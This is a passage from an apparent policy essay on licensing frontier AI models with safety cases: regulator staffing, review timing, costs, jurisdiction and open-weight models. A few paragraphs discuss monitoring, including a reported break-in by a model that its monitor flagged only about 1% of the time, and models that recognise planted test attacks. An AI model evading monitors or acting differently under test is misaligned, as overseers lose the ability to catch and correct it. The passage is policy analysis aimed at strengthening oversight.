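- Full review of every model, with three times the work because assessors also examine confidential evidence and repeat tests: 1,344 person-months, or about 134 assessors

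The range is wide because the number of releases and the saving on upgrades are guesses. The Gemini reviewers used mostly published material, so the highest figure may be the most realistic for a body with real powers. Managers, lawyers and inspectors would add to it. Even so, the total is well within what governments already pay for in other industries. ONR, for example, employs several hundred people.

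Finding staff would be harder than paying them. Ball wrote in June that he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. By his account, senior officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and much of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order during the crisis.

Experts also move between companies and the bodies that oversee them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services. Ball advised on the report before joining OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an assessor who may soon want a job at the company has a reason to be lenient.

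Outside auditors could do some of the work. SB 813 allows a developer to pay its auditor at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again would still have an incentive to please the developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The panel's idea of letting the state assign auditors would address this incentive better than a rule about payment, if there are enough competent auditors.

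### When review takes longer than a model stays new

A team of eight could complete the 16 person-months of work in two months. To finish in the 12 days (0.4 months) that OpenAI waited after its limited release, a regulator would need 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 people on one model, even if the work could be divided among that many. The government may have started reviewing GPT-5.6 before the limited release, and it has not published what it checked.

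Delay is expensive for developers. Ball explains that a company recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, a two-month wait could use up half of it. He thinks delay also harms safety, because developers learn how well safeguards work by observing large numbers of real users.

A regulator can shorten the wait for a licence by starting its assessment earlier. ONR assesses a reactor in stages during construction, and an AI regulator could likewise examine the hazard analysis before training, the controls during training and the test results at the end. Only the last stage would delay the release. The developer would have to write its safety case while it could still change the design, which would also help prevent "paper safety".

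The regulator must then decide which changes to the model require reassessment. The Commons committee wants reassessment after any material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use. California's DMV dropped a similar rule for driverless vehicles after operators complained that "material" was unclear. An AI licence could define a material change in advance, for instance as a rise of ten percentage points on a specified hacking test, or permission for the model to edit its own monitoring software.

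*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, proposes that developers keep a safety case up to date by linking its claims to measurements that software checks while the model is in use. If one claim is that the monitoring system catches at least 90% of planted attacks, and the weekly test result falls to 80%, the software would mark that claim, and every claim that relies on it, for review. Staff would then repair the system, restrict the model or change the argument. The original limits would still set the threshold. A regulator could receive the same alert, but would need a separate legal power to stop the model.

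A dynamic safety case would work best for failures that somebody had thought to measure. In Anthropic's later replay of the Mythos 5 break-in, its monitoring system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. A dynamic safety case that counted such alerts would have shown no problem. Planted attacks are a better measure because the developer knows how many the monitoring system should flag, but the model may recognise them as tests.

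### One licence for many harms

An offshore platform produces oil or gas in one place, whereas the same AI model can write software, give medical advice and help with hiring. One body could not judge every harm that might result. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions, and it wants a single AI oversight body. It also suggests high-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

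The California panel limits itself to catastrophic risk. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health, though its members argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make those harms easier to assess. Starting with catastrophic risk is reasonable because existing regulators are more likely to have authority over a biased hiring tool than over a model that can attack computer networks in many countries.

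A licence could also depend on who gets access. The terms that ended the Fable 5 dispute did this in a crude way: they limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations and restored public access to the version with more safeguards. A safety case for release to 50 known hospitals or software companies can rely on contracts, named users and close monitoring. For a public release, the developer has to assume that some users will try to misuse the model.

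### Costs and jurisdiction

Companies with large revenues can absorb the cost of a safety case more easily than new ones. If a full case cost $10 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brought in $10 billion and 10% for one that brought in $100 million. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that OpenAI, which now supports mandatory rules, could gain from requirements that poorer competitors struggle to meet.

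OpenAI has argued that the rules should apply mainly to the biggest AI companies. A threshold would exempt most small firms, and ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve applications that did not significantly increase a licensed model's abilities. A company just large enough to need its first licence would still be at a disadvantage. A regulator could help such newcomers by publishing accepted safety cases with the dangerous details removed, although offshore oil and gas operators have generally kept theirs private.

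A free-speech challenge could also delay licensing in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count as speech, but he recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing regime anyway. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but the June order offered no public version of either.

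Britain has a different problem, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing because companies might withhold their models from Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers an international agreement with checks by independent experts. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

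Reynolds is right that a British licence could not stop a company from training a dangerous model in Texas, whereas ONR can keep a reactor from starting because the reactor is in Britain. A licence could still control which models British hospitals, banks and government departments use, and a company would have to weigh the cost of compliance against losing those customers. Reynolds's argument is stronger against rules that only Britain adopts than against rules shared with the EU or California.

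### Private models and published weights

Requiring a licence only for public release would miss some of the most capable models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes that companies use their strongest models internally first and sometimes never release them. It wants US officials to include such models when deciding which to review. A company might also keep a model private to avoid needing a licence.

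The Commons committee would apply safeguards during development, and ControlAI would require a licence before training. The California panel wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit that use. A regulator could also require permission before a company moves a model from a small, closely monitored test to wide use inside the company. Anthropic already conducts its own review at that point. Outside assessors would need access to the company's systems and staff, because no customer would see the model and a published report might leave out how employees use it.

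Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The regulator cannot usefully suspend the licence, and the developer cannot repair the copies or monitor their use. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The safety case would therefore have to show that the model is safe enough without any of the controls that a hosted service relies on.

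An inability argument may be the only kind available for an open-weight model, and it would have to allow for improvements that other people make later. A developer could test the argument by paying a skilled team to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for a dangerous task, then measuring what it can do. If the team succeeded in a month, the regulator should assume that others would too. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards before any irreversible release, but it notes that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models. Unless the Chinese government required a safety case, British users could download a model that a British regulator had refused to license.
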